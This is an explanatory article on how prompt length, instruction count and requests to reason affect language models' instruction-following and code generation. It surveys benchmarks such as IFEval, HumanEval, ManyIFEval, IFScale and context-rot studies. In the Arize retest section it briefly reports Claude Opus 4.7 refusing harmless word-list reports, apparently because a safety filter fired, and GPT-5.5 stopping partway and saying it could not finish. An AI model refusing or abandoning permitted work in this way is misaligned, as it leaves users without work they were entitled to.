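# How prompt length, prompt complexity and requests to reason affect instruction-following and code generation

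## What are prompts, instructions and requests to reason, and how is a model's success scored?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People guide it with a prompt, which is all the text the model has before it starts to answer. A prompt may be a one-line question, but developers now often include long lists of rules, and users paste in documents, examples and project files. Many prompts also ask the model to think step by step. There is usually a good reason for these additions, but they can make a model less reliable. It may follow one rule and ignore another, or write a program that fails where a shorter prompt would have produced one that works. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens and which addition causes it, and they use a few basic terms.

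### Tokens, prompts and kinds of model

Models read and write text in tokens. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens of English make about 75 words and that one token is about four characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives 3.5 characters per token for its Claude models. Different models split the same text differently, so a token count is exact only for a specific model. Every model also has a context window, the number of tokens it can work with in one request, and a limit on its output. An answer that reaches the output limit is truncated, meaning it breaks off before the end, and a truncated program will usually not run.

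Part of the prompt often comes from the developer, who places standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's message. Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts for its Claude chat apps (Willison, 2026). *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (Anthropic, 2026), the 1 September system prompt for one of the Claude models, runs to several thousand words. Some of its rules are plain bans, such as one on the word "genuinely". Others are conditional, such as the rules against using bullet points when declining a task and against cursing unless the user asks for it or curses a lot. One rule applies only after the model has refused to reproduce a song lyric, and requires it to refuse reworded versions of the request too. Anthropic may also append a reminder to a user's message to help the model keep following its instructions in long conversations.

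An assistant of this kind has to follow every rule in every reply, including rules that matter in only one conversation in a thousand. If it occasionally breaks a rule as the prompt grows, the user will seldom know the rule existed. Breaking a rule about the word "genuinely" is harmless, but giving diet targets to someone who shows signs of an eating disorder, when a rule forbids it, may cause harm.

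What a prompt can achieve also depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Anthropic describes such models as "not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions". A chat model, also called an instruction-tuned model, is a base model with further training, typically on examples of good answers and on human rankings of its own answers. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) recounts that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

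A reasoning model has had another kind of training and writes out its reasoning at length before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it. The user may never see this reasoning, but OpenAI notes that its tokens still count as output, so the output can be very long even when the visible reply is only two lines.

### Four additions to one coding request

Experiments on prompts vary at least four things, and it is easy to mistake one for another. A short request, adapted from a problem in the coding test HumanEval, shows the difference:

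*Respond with a Python function in one code block. The function takes a list of integers and adds up the odd numbers that stand at even positions.*

Positions count from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the right result is 5 + 7 = 12.

| Addition | Text that the prompt gains | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens | Two pages of minutes from an unrelated meeting | The prompt is longer and the task is the same |
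| More instructions | "Give the function a docstring. Name its argument `numbers`. Indent with four spaces." | Three more things to get right, which hardly touch one another |
| Instructions that interact | "Write the body as one line. Keep every line under 60 characters. Use no one-letter names." | Keeping one rule makes another harder to keep |
| A request to reason | "Think carefully and logically, explaining your answer step by step." | The model writes many more tokens before or around the code |

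The meeting minutes are filler, which is text the task doesn't need. Researchers add filler to study the effect of length by itself. The docstring (a short description inside the code), the argument name and the indentation are each a constraint, a single requirement that can be checked.

Three of the rules interact. A natural one-line body is `return sum(number for number in numbers[::2] if number % 2 == 1)`, which is 68 characters long with its indentation and breaks the length limit. Shortening `number` to `n` fixes the length but breaks the ban on one-letter names. Using `num` works and brings the line to 59 characters, but the model has to consider all three rules together to find that solution.

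Few real instructions are independent of one another. Under Kutomanov's strict definition, instructions are independent only if each governs its own part of the answer, the parts do not overlap, and the right answers to the whole are exactly the combinations of right answers to the parts. A word limit, a paragraph count and a ban on capitals fail that test because they all apply to the same text. An experiment that goes from five such rules to fifty therefore adds instructions, tokens and interactions at once, and we cannot tell from a lower score which of them caused the drop.

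The wording of the request to reason comes from *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026), which compared coding prompts with and without the request. It adds ten words to the prompt and mainly affects the length of the output. It is also an instruction, so the model has to reconcile the request for an explanation with the opening sentence's request for a function in one code block.

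### Where the request to reason came from

The practice goes back to January 2022, when *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described a way to get a model to write out intermediate steps without further training. The method puts worked examples into the prompt before the real question. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11, but the paper's version first showed that two cans of three make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. After eight such examples, a large model wrote its own steps for the next question. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models of the day on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Small models gained nothing, and their steps were fluent but illogical.

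Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin and, after the model responded, prompted it again with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of that year, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of word problems. Accuracy on commonsense questions did not improve. A prompt with examples is called "few-shot" and one without them is called "zero-shot". The term "chain-of-thought prompting" now covers both forms.

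Wei and colleagues found that writing out reasoning steps helped only when the steps had content and came before the answer. Replacing them with a row of dots did not help, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come merely from the extra computation that more tokens give the model. Steps written after the answer did not work as well, which suggests that they do more than call up relevant knowledge.

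Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical account of how this limits them. A transformer that must answer at once can carry out no more operations in sequence than it has layers. If it first writes T intermediate tokens and reads each one back, the limit rises to T. Formally, a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in a small class called AC⁰ without intermediate tokens. These are roughly the problems that a shallow circuit can solve in parallel. With T intermediate tokens, and internal vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T gates can solve.

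Li and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks where the order of operations matters, such as applying a series of permutations. Without written steps, the models needed many layers or failed. But these results only concern what a transformer with suitable weights could compute. They don't show that a particular chat model will write the right steps when asked to.

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) studied what the steps do inside one small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which they trained to multiply numbers of several digits with written working. Training on working that contained only numbers and symbols did no harm. They then altered single values in the working to see how the rest changed. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4, the model gave 8493 × 7 as 59471 instead of 59451. Written values thus behave much like variables in a program,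 which would also explain the dots, since a row of dots stores no values. The exception was when the multiplier was 1, where the model tended to copy the other number and ignore the altered digit. Where written values do act like variables, a wrong value affects whatever comes after it.

### Scoring instruction-following

Counting how many instructions a model follows requires checking its answers. Human checkers are slow and expensive, and a second language model used as a judge can be wrong or biased. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, avoided both problems by using only instructions that a simple program can verify. Their test, IFEval, has 25 types of instruction, including a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a ban on commas and an answer entirely in capitals. They built its 541 prompts by attaching one to three of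 these instructions to a task, removing illogical combinations, varying the phrasing and editing the results by hand.

Such a test produces two scores. The per-instruction rate is the share of instructions the model follows, and the all-instructions rate is the share of answers that follow every instruction. Suppose a model answers four prompts with three instructions each and breaks two of the twelve. Its per-instruction rate is 10 out of 12, or 83%. Its all-instructions rate is 50% if the two failures are in different answers and 75% if they are in the same one. Zhou and colleagues call these measures instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the first and 76.9% on the second. The gap tends to widen as prompts contain more instructions, so one score is a poor guide to the other.

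Even a program can misjudge an answer. A model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may set the phrase in bold, and a plain text search then misses it because of the asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score alongside the strict one. The loose check also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes the bold marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. But it can wrongly accept an answer, since one that exceeds its word limit may pass once its first line is removed. GPT-4's scores differed by about two percentage points between the two checks.

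### Scoring code

Code can be checked more directly, by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems written by hand because the training data already held published solutions to many existing problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. Unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, then run the finished function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. The score doesn't depend on similarity to a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job.

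A model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed every test, and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, the share of programs that pass. Pass@1 is therefore the success rate of a single attempt, which is what matters to a user who asks only once. The largest version of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, passed the original version of the odd-numbers problem above about one time in six. Its pass@1 over the whole set of problems was 28.8%.

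*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a month after HumanEval appeared. The researchers collected 974 short tasks from crowd workers, with three tests each, and included the tests in the prompt. Some tasks were ambiguous; one asked for the number of squares in a rectangle without giving further detail. The researchers inspected and corrected part of the set to produce 426 hand-verified problems. On 100 problems that exist in both versions, the same model's performance rose from 63% to 79% with the edited text.

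Because both sets have been public since 2021, newer models may have been trained on their solutions. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests and records when each came out, so that a tester can use only those newer than a model's training data. By May 2024 the set held 511 problems with about 17 tests each, and the model does not see the tests that decide the score. The precaution was justified, because one DeepSeek model did markedly worse on LeetCode problems that came out after August 2023 than on earlier ones.

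Pass@1 measures only whether the program works, not whether it has a docstring or keeps its lines short, so a model can get a perfect score while breaking half the rules in its prompt. A correct program can also fail if the tester's script can't find the code in the reply, which is why Rudyk and colleagues used prompts that required a single code block. The way an answer is extracted can change scores considerably. Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of inference. Without a request to reason, the model scored 12.7% with one phrase for drawing out the final answer and 54.3% with another. With "Let's think step by step", it scored 54.8% and 52.3% respectively. The same request therefore either quadrupled the model's accuracy or slightly lowered it, depending on the phrase used to extract the answer.

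## How many instructions can a model follow at once?

A model can follow almost every instruction in a long prompt and still rarely follow all of them. Suppose a prompt contains n instructions and the model follows each one with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it follows all of them is then p^n. If p = 0.99, this is 0.90 for 10 instructions, 0.37 for 100 and 0.007 for 500.

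By the same formula, a model that must follow all 100 instructions in nine out of ten answers can miss only about one instruction in a thousand. With 500 instructions, it can miss only about one in five thousand.

Independence means that a failure on one instruction gives no information about the others. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts with 100 instructions each and misses 100 of the 10,000 instructions, or 1%. If the misses are independent, about 37 answers follow every instruction. If all the misses are in one answer, perhaps because it broke off early, the other 99 answers follow every instruction. If each answer has exactly one miss, no answer follows every instruction. The formula also assumes that p stays the same as instructions are added. If a model follows each instruction less reliably when there are more of them, a rate measured on short prompts gives too high a prediction.

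### Up to ten instructions, in prose and code

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *When Instructions Multiply*. Their benchmark, ManyIFEval, takes 216 writing tasks from IFEval, such as a blog post about sleeping well, and adds between one and ten instructions to each. They combined only instructions that a single answer can satisfy. Each task appears with every number of instructions, so differences between tasks can't explain a lower score. Programs checked the answers of ten models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o followed every instruction in 94% of answers with one instruction, 57% with five and 21% with ten.

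For four of the models, the table compares the observed rate of following all ten instructions with two predictions, each calculated as p^10. The value of p is the average success rate for an instruction, measured either when it is given alone or when it is one of ten.

| Model | Rate alone | Rate among ten | p^10 from rate alone | p^10 from rate among ten | Observed, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
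| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 74% | 39% | 5% | 4% |

Harada and colleagues made the comparison more carefully, with a separate success rate for each kind of instruction. When they predicted the success rate for ten instructions by multiplying the rates measured for each instruction alone, they were off by 34 percentage points on average. The error fell to 2 points when they used the rates measured with all ten instructions present. So the failures were close to independent, but each instruction was followed less reliably when it was given with others. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025), which also tested up to ten instructions, attributes an important part of the decline to tension and conflict between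 them.

The decline is regular enough to forecast. Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning inputs into a probability, with the number of instructions as its only input. It predicted, to within about 10 points, how often a model would follow every instruction in a prompt, even for combinations of instructions that were not in the fitting data. When fitted on prompts with up to nine instructions, it predicted the result for ten with an average error of 3 points. When fitted only on prompts with up to five, the error was 15 points. About 500 scored answers were enough for a stable estimate. Developers can use the formula to estimate how well a model will follow instructions of a familiar kind, but not to identify which instruction will fail.

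In code, a single rule can account for most of the failures. The companion test, StyleMBPP, adds one to six style rules to each of the 500 test problems in MBPP. The rules require an MIT licence notice, two-space indentation, a docstring in each function, lines of at most 79 characters, variable names of at least three characters, and a particular way of testing for True, False and None. The share of responses that followed every rule given fell from 93% with one rule to 68% with six for GPT-4o, from 97% to 13% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 96% to 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

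Most of that collapse came from the limit on line length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time alongside the other five. The model's average per-instruction rate with six rules was still 80%. Using that average as p would predict that 26% of programs follow all six (0.80^6), but this estimate is too high when one rule fails almost every time.

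The programs themselves kept working, and the share that passed all the tests stayed fairly stable as the style rules accumulated.

Using a model as a judge could also have made the decline look smaller. GPT-4o judged that the ManyIFEval answers followed every instruction in 81.5% of cases with five instructions and 65.7% with ten. The checking programs gave 57.4% and 21.3%.

### Hundreds and thousands of required words

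Ten instructions are few for a production system prompt. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested up to 500 by making every instruction the same simple kind. Their test, IFScale, asks a model to write a business report using all the exact words on a list, such as "accountability" or "strategy". The words come from the annual reports that companies file with the US financial regulator. The list grows from 10 words to 500 in steps of 10, with five random selections at each step, and a program searches the report for each word.

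They tested 20 models in July 2025, with scores that are per-instruction rates. The best at 500 words was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with just under 69%. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three shapes of decline, which these four models illustrate:

| Model | Shape of decline | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Threshold | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
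| o3 (high effort) | Threshold | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Linear | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Exponential | 98.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |

In threshold decline, a model's score stays almost perfect up to 150 or more required words, then falls faster and varies more from run to run. In linear decline, the score falls steadily across the range. In exponential decline, it drops early and levels off between 7% and 15%. Even on the best of these curves, few answers are likely to be faultless. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's misses at 100 required words were independent, only about one report in five would contain all 100.

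As the list grew, models mostly left words out instead of using a related form, such as "strategic" for "strategy". Some also wrote reports that were short for the number of words they had to include. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list, and its reports became less coherent. This crowding makes it harder to say what IFScale measures. Listing the words would be trivial, but Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked again whenever a model returned a bare list, refused, or wrote a report that another model judged incoherent. All the words must therefore fit into the same readable text. Kutomanov objects that adding words therefore also makes the writing task harder.

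Models tested on IFScale also favoured earlier instructions. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the rate in the first third. When the list had few words, there was almost no bias. The ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 words. For GPT-4.1 mini, it was 3.4 at 100 words and 2.9 at 250. Beyond 300 words, most ratios fell to between 1.0 and 1.5, because the models were missing words throughout the list. Putting the important rules first may therefore help with a moderately long list, but it isn't dependable. *Deconstructing instruction-following*, which tested five models with up to 20 constraints, found biases towards late positions as well as early ones.

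Newer models soon exceeded these limits. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring and evaluating AI applications, repeated the experiment. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* first retests three of the original models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their curves had the same shapes as before, with differences of under 3 points for short lists and about 10 points at 500 words. The newer models included all 500 words, and Arize saw them fail substantially only after enlarging the vocabulary to 10,000 words.

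DeepSeek V4 Pro failed much as the older models had, dropping words from about 750 onwards and missing nearly half of them at 2,000. The other three failed in new ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 often refused, with an error from Anthropic's interface. Arize suspects a safety filter, since long random lists sometimes put words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" together. After Arize removed suspicious words and retried the refused requests, the model still included only about half of 5,000 words.
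- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words. Beyond that, it sometimes spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.
- GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. With longer lists it sometimes stopped partway and explained politely that it couldn't finish such a report.

The match with the old curves makes it unlikely that Arize ran an easier test. Still, the GPT-5.5 results rest on only 92 requests, and the filtering and retries make Claude's curve look better than it should. Arize intends to publish a formal paper. It calls required words a proxy for instructions in general, but still concludes that a prompt with 2,000 instructions will probably work and that the remaining problem is verification, which its products address. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words misses about 50 of them in every report, which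 may be acceptable for vocabulary but not for a list of safety rules.

### Why eighty mixed rules can be harder than five hundred words

Two months after Arize's rerun, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reported a far lower limit. Eliav asked five models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and the score was the all-instructions rate across 160 answers for each model at each number of rules.

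Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an essay that followed every rule 94% of the time with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger of two Qwen models never did so, while Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in three essays out of 160 and the smaller Qwen model in one. With 120 rules, no model succeeded.

The format and placement of the rules made little difference to this floor. Eliav wrote the rules as markdown, plain text, continuous prose and a table, and placed them in either the system prompt or the user's message. All the versions were near zero by 80 rules. At 160 rules, placement changed the per-instruction rate by up to 8.7 points, but moving the rules into the user's message helped two models, hurt two and had no clear effect on the fifth. Format had a large effect on only one model, Gemini Flash, whose per-instruction rate with 40 rules was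 18 points lower for prose than for plain text. In such cases, its visible replies often contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its own checking of the rules.

The different scoring methods explain part of the contrast with Arize. By Eliav's standard, GPT-5.5 would almost certainly fail every time at 5,000 words, since 0.99^5000 is practically zero. But scoring can't explain the whole gap. A model that followed each of 80 rules 99% of the time, independently, would write a faultless essay 45% of the time. The newer models Arize tested also included every word from a list of 500, about six times as many items.

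If a model followed each instruction about 95% of the time, it would follow all 80 in 1.7% of essays (0.95^80), or about three in 160, which is similar to Eliav's results. But compounding doesn't fully explain those results, because the success rate at 80 rules was just as low when Eliav counted only the five fixed ones. A model that kept each of those 95% of the time would keep all five in 77% of essays, so models must have followed the fixed rules much less reliably as word rules were added. A likely reason is that every required word takes up room in a short essay with a set word count, whereas IFScale's report can grow to hold its list.

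The two studies also tested different models. Eliav's were mostly smaller and cheaper than Arize's, and both Qwen models ran with reasoning switched off. We need results from the same models on a different kind of instruction to see how much depends on the task.

### Twelve constraints of many kinds

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) applies a test called Constraint Saturation Evaluation to 15 models, including all four of the newer models that Arize used. Each prompt asks for a short text that meets between 1 and 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. A prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters and no letter "e". Another constraint requires a sentence that correctly states its own number of words. Software rejects combinations that no text could satisfy and checks every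 answer.

Once GPT-5.5 had seven constraints, it followed all of them less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that point at six constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other 12 models at three or fewer. So GPT-5.5, which could work 99% of 5,000 words into a report, usually broke at least one of seven mixed constraints. This is strong evidence that the number of instructions a model can follow means little unless we also know what kind they are.

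A required word is one of the easiest constraints to meet, because the model only has to include it once. A limit on the number of sentences or paragraphs depends on the whole text, so the model has to keep track of it while writing. Vasileva found that with each added constraint, the success rate for structural constraints like these fell twice as fast, relative to its original level, as the rate for constraints on words and letters. Models met a required number of sentences essentially every time when it was the only constraint, but only 54% of the time over the test as a whole. They avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% of the time over the whole test.

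Compliance was most likely to decline for constraints with many near misses, such as a text of 48 words when the prompt asked for 50. Vasileva measured near misses by calculating a score that gave them partial credit, then subtracting the strict pass rate. A wide gap suggests that a model understood the constraint but couldn't meet it exactly. The size of the gap was a better predictor of how fast compliance would decline than the constraint's initial difficulty.

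Averaged over all 15 models, the per-instruction rate with k constraints closely followed 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1). Vasileva fitted this curve to results for one to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to twelve were off by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The all-instructions rate fell much faster and was below 4% at nine constraints.

Such averages don't fit p^n, even when failures within each model are nearly independent. At eight constraints, the models followed 41% of individual constraints and met all eight in 5.7% of answers, although 0.41^8 is less than 0.1%. Mixing strong and weak models can produce a difference of this size. If half the models followed each constraint 80% of the time and the other half 2%, the average would also be 41%. But the strong half would meet all eight constraints in 17% of answers, so the overall rate would be about 8%. Differences between easy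 and hard constraints have the same effect.

Vasileva therefore tested independence directly, by measuring how often pairs of constraints failed together for each model. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means two constraints always fail together, the average was 0.07. Most of the pairs with a stronger association depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a fixed number of sentences and an acrostic had an association of 0.50, because a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks both.

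This independence may not hold in other tasks. In another version of the study, Vasileva had ten models that accept images choose objects from generated scenes under one to eight constraints, and the association was 0.89. A model that misread the scene tended to break all the constraints at once, so its average rate of meeting individual constraints would have been a poor guide to how often it met them all.

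Repeating a prompt helps less than it would if a model's attempts were independent. In that case, a model that succeeds with probability p would succeed at least once in five attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5. For the three models that Vasileva tested this way, the formula predicted gains of 51 to 54 points where repetition should help most, but the largest observed gains were 22 to 24 points. A model that fails on a prompt once will therefore often fail on it again. Five attempts, or a second pass to correct its own answer, raised the number of constraints a model could handle by only one or two. Asking the model to plan first didn't raise the number at all.

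DeepSeek V4 Pro followed only 22% of constraints and Kimi K2.6 16%, but these scores may partly reflect how the models delivered their answers. Llama 3.1 70B, a much older model, followed 45%. DeepSeek and Kimi often left out the tags that were supposed to mark the final answer, in which case the program scored the entire response, including any stray reasoning. Vasileva also reports that the output budget, unlike planning, affected the results. Such problems are less likely to explain the strong models' results, but the study dates from August 2026 and so doesn't cover the models released that autumn.

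### Measuring capacity in word replacements

If the answer depends so heavily on the kind of instruction, a comparison of models needs a standard kind. Kutomanov uses rules such as "lake -> stone", which tells the model to replace every "lake" in a text with "stone". The text is a meaningless stream of nouns, so the model doesn't need to know about a topic or write anything coherent. Each rule has its own word to replace, and no replacement word appears elsewhere in the text, so following one rule can't make another harder to follow. A program checks each position for the correct word and counts each replacement as a separate success or failure.

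Kutomanov applied the method to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. The test used 2,958 requests, each with 1 to 256 rules and a text of 20 to 10,240 words, which gave 642,430 replacements to score.

The calculation of capacity works like a budget. It uses the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a probability into a number that can be added and subtracted. The statistical model first estimates the logit for an easy reference task with one rule. It then subtracts the logit that corresponds to the chosen success rate, such as 95%. The difference, Δ, is the amount of accuracy the model can afford to lose. Each further rule r has a price a(r), the amount by which it lowers the logit. The total price of m rules is

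C(m) = a(2) + a(3) + … + a(m)

and the capacity is the largest m for which C(m) is no greater than Δ. A final fraction of a rule uses up whatever remains of the budget.

GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 to 38 rules with 95% of its replacements correct. If each rule applied only once and the errors were independent, it would get all 37 right only about 15% of the time, since 0.95^37 is about 0.15.

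The capacity also depends on how often the rules apply. It fell to about 18 to 19 rules when every word in the text needed replacing. In one comparison, the model had to apply eight rules to each of two texts. It made about half of the replacements correctly in the text with only eight different words, all of which had to change. In the text with 64 different words, it made almost all of the replacements correctly, even though that text was longer.

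Even with the simplest possible instructions, then, a model's capacity depends on the success rate required and the kind of text. Kutomanov hopes to use such measurements to express the load of any prompt as an equivalent number of replacement rules, but has so far measured only one model. Its accuracy also depended on the length of the text, even after accounting for the number and density of rules. Early in its answer, the model was about equally accurate on texts of 41 to 320 words and steadily less accurate on longer ones.

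## Does a longer prompt do harm by its length alone?

GPT-4o mini replaced words less accurately in Kutomanov's longer texts, but those texts also gave it more words to copy and replace. Most tests of long prompts have the same problem, because adding tokens also adds content, which may create more work, hide the passage that the model needs, or contradict that passage. An experimenter must keep the task fixed and add only filler to measure the effect of length, and must keep the length fixed and change what the added text says to measure distraction. Researchers who have tried to separate the two effects disagree about which one harms performance.

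### Tests of long inputs up to mid-2025

The best-known test hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long, unrelated document, the "haystack", and asks the model about it. Leading models eventually scored almost perfectly, but the question usually shares words with the needle, so a model can succeed by matching words.

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) gave models problems that required combining two facts. For example, given that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, the model must say whether Samantha is younger than Julian. They put each fact in its own short paragraph and added filler to lengthen the prompt to as many as 3,000 tokens. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% at about 250 tokens to 68% at 3,000, even though all five could accept far longer prompts.

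Passages from books mostly did more harm than paragraphs from other problems of the same kind, although Levy et al. had expected the opposite.

 

In the version of the test that best isolated length, the filler consisted only of copies of the two key paragraphs, so the model had no irrelevant text to search through or ignore. Accuracy still fell with length in every model, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant text. Accuracy also depended on position, with most models doing best when the key paragraphs came last and some doing worst when they were in the middle.

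Part of the decline came from models failing to follow instructions. The prompts asked for "true" or "false", but as the input grew, some models more often replied that they lacked the information to answer. When Levy and colleagues asked for reasoning followed by an answer, longer inputs made most models more likely to give the answer first, and those responses were more often wrong. In *LIFBench* (2024), which tests instruction-following at greater lengths, most models' scores also fell significantly as inputs grew, particularly beyond 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, though GPT-4o's fell relatively little.

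*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) made the needle harder to find by removing the words it shared with the question. A model might have to name the character who has been to Helsinki when the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The text leaves out that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

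Such declines are called "context rot" after *Context Rot* (2025), a report on 18 models by Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software. The report distinguishes irrelevant text from distractors, which are close to the question's subject but don't answer it. If the question is about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input.

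Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the surrounding documents. All 18 models found the needle more easily in the shuffled text than in the coherent original. Both versions contained the same sentences, so length cannot explain the difference.

### When a model can recite everything it needs

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether long prompts do harm even when a model can find the relevant passage every time. They divided familiar problems into evidence, which contained all the information needed, and a question, which said what to do with it. For a HumanEval problem, the evidence was the function's first line and description, and the question was the instruction to write the code. Each prompt gave the evidence in one piece at the very beginning, where models find information most easily, then up to 30,000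 tokens of filler, then the question.

Besides HumanEval and GSM8K, the benchmarks included MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, and a simple addition task called VarSum. A VarSum prompt lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the total of three. The filler came from essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham.

In a separate run, the models had to copy out the evidence and question word for word, and any difference counted as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model from 2024, copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly with 30,000 tokens of filler, the same number as without filler. Yet its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral-7B, another small chat model, copied 99% of the VarSum problems exactly at that length but got only 2% of the sums right, down from 68%.

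Llama's pass rate on the HumanEval coding problems fell from 57.3% to 9.7%, and Mistral's fell from 34.8% to zero, even though Mistral copied the problems more accurately than before. A pass rate can't show whether the models wrote faulty programs or stopped writing usable functions at all.

The copying test has a weakness, since its prompt included an instruction to recite the problem before solving it and the ordinary prompt did not. The test therefore shows that the model could find the evidence when told to look for it, but not that the model used the right evidence while solving the problem.

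Essays may also distract a model, so Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with whitespace as the filler, and then with the filler masked. A transformer draws on earlier tokens through attention. Masking blocks attention to the filler, so the model processes only the evidence and the question, but the position numbers still count the masked tokens, which keeps the two parts 30,000 positions apart. In another version, they put whitespace before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question. The table gives the change in Llama's accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each filler.

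| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Whitespace in between | Masked filler in between | Whitespace before both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 96–97% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| MMLU | 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| HumanEval | 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |

On MMLU, Llama lost about 20 points whatever the filler was, which is what we would expect if length caused the loss. On VarSum and HumanEval, the loss was much smaller when the evidence was next to the question, so the distance between them also mattered.

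The smaller differences are not very reliable, because the researchers ran each experiment only once. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K without filler ranges from 64.2% to 70.6% across their tables. For Llama on HumanEval with whitespace, the loss is 19.4 points in their text but 31.7 in their detailed results. However, a 20-point loss on 1,000 MMLU questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

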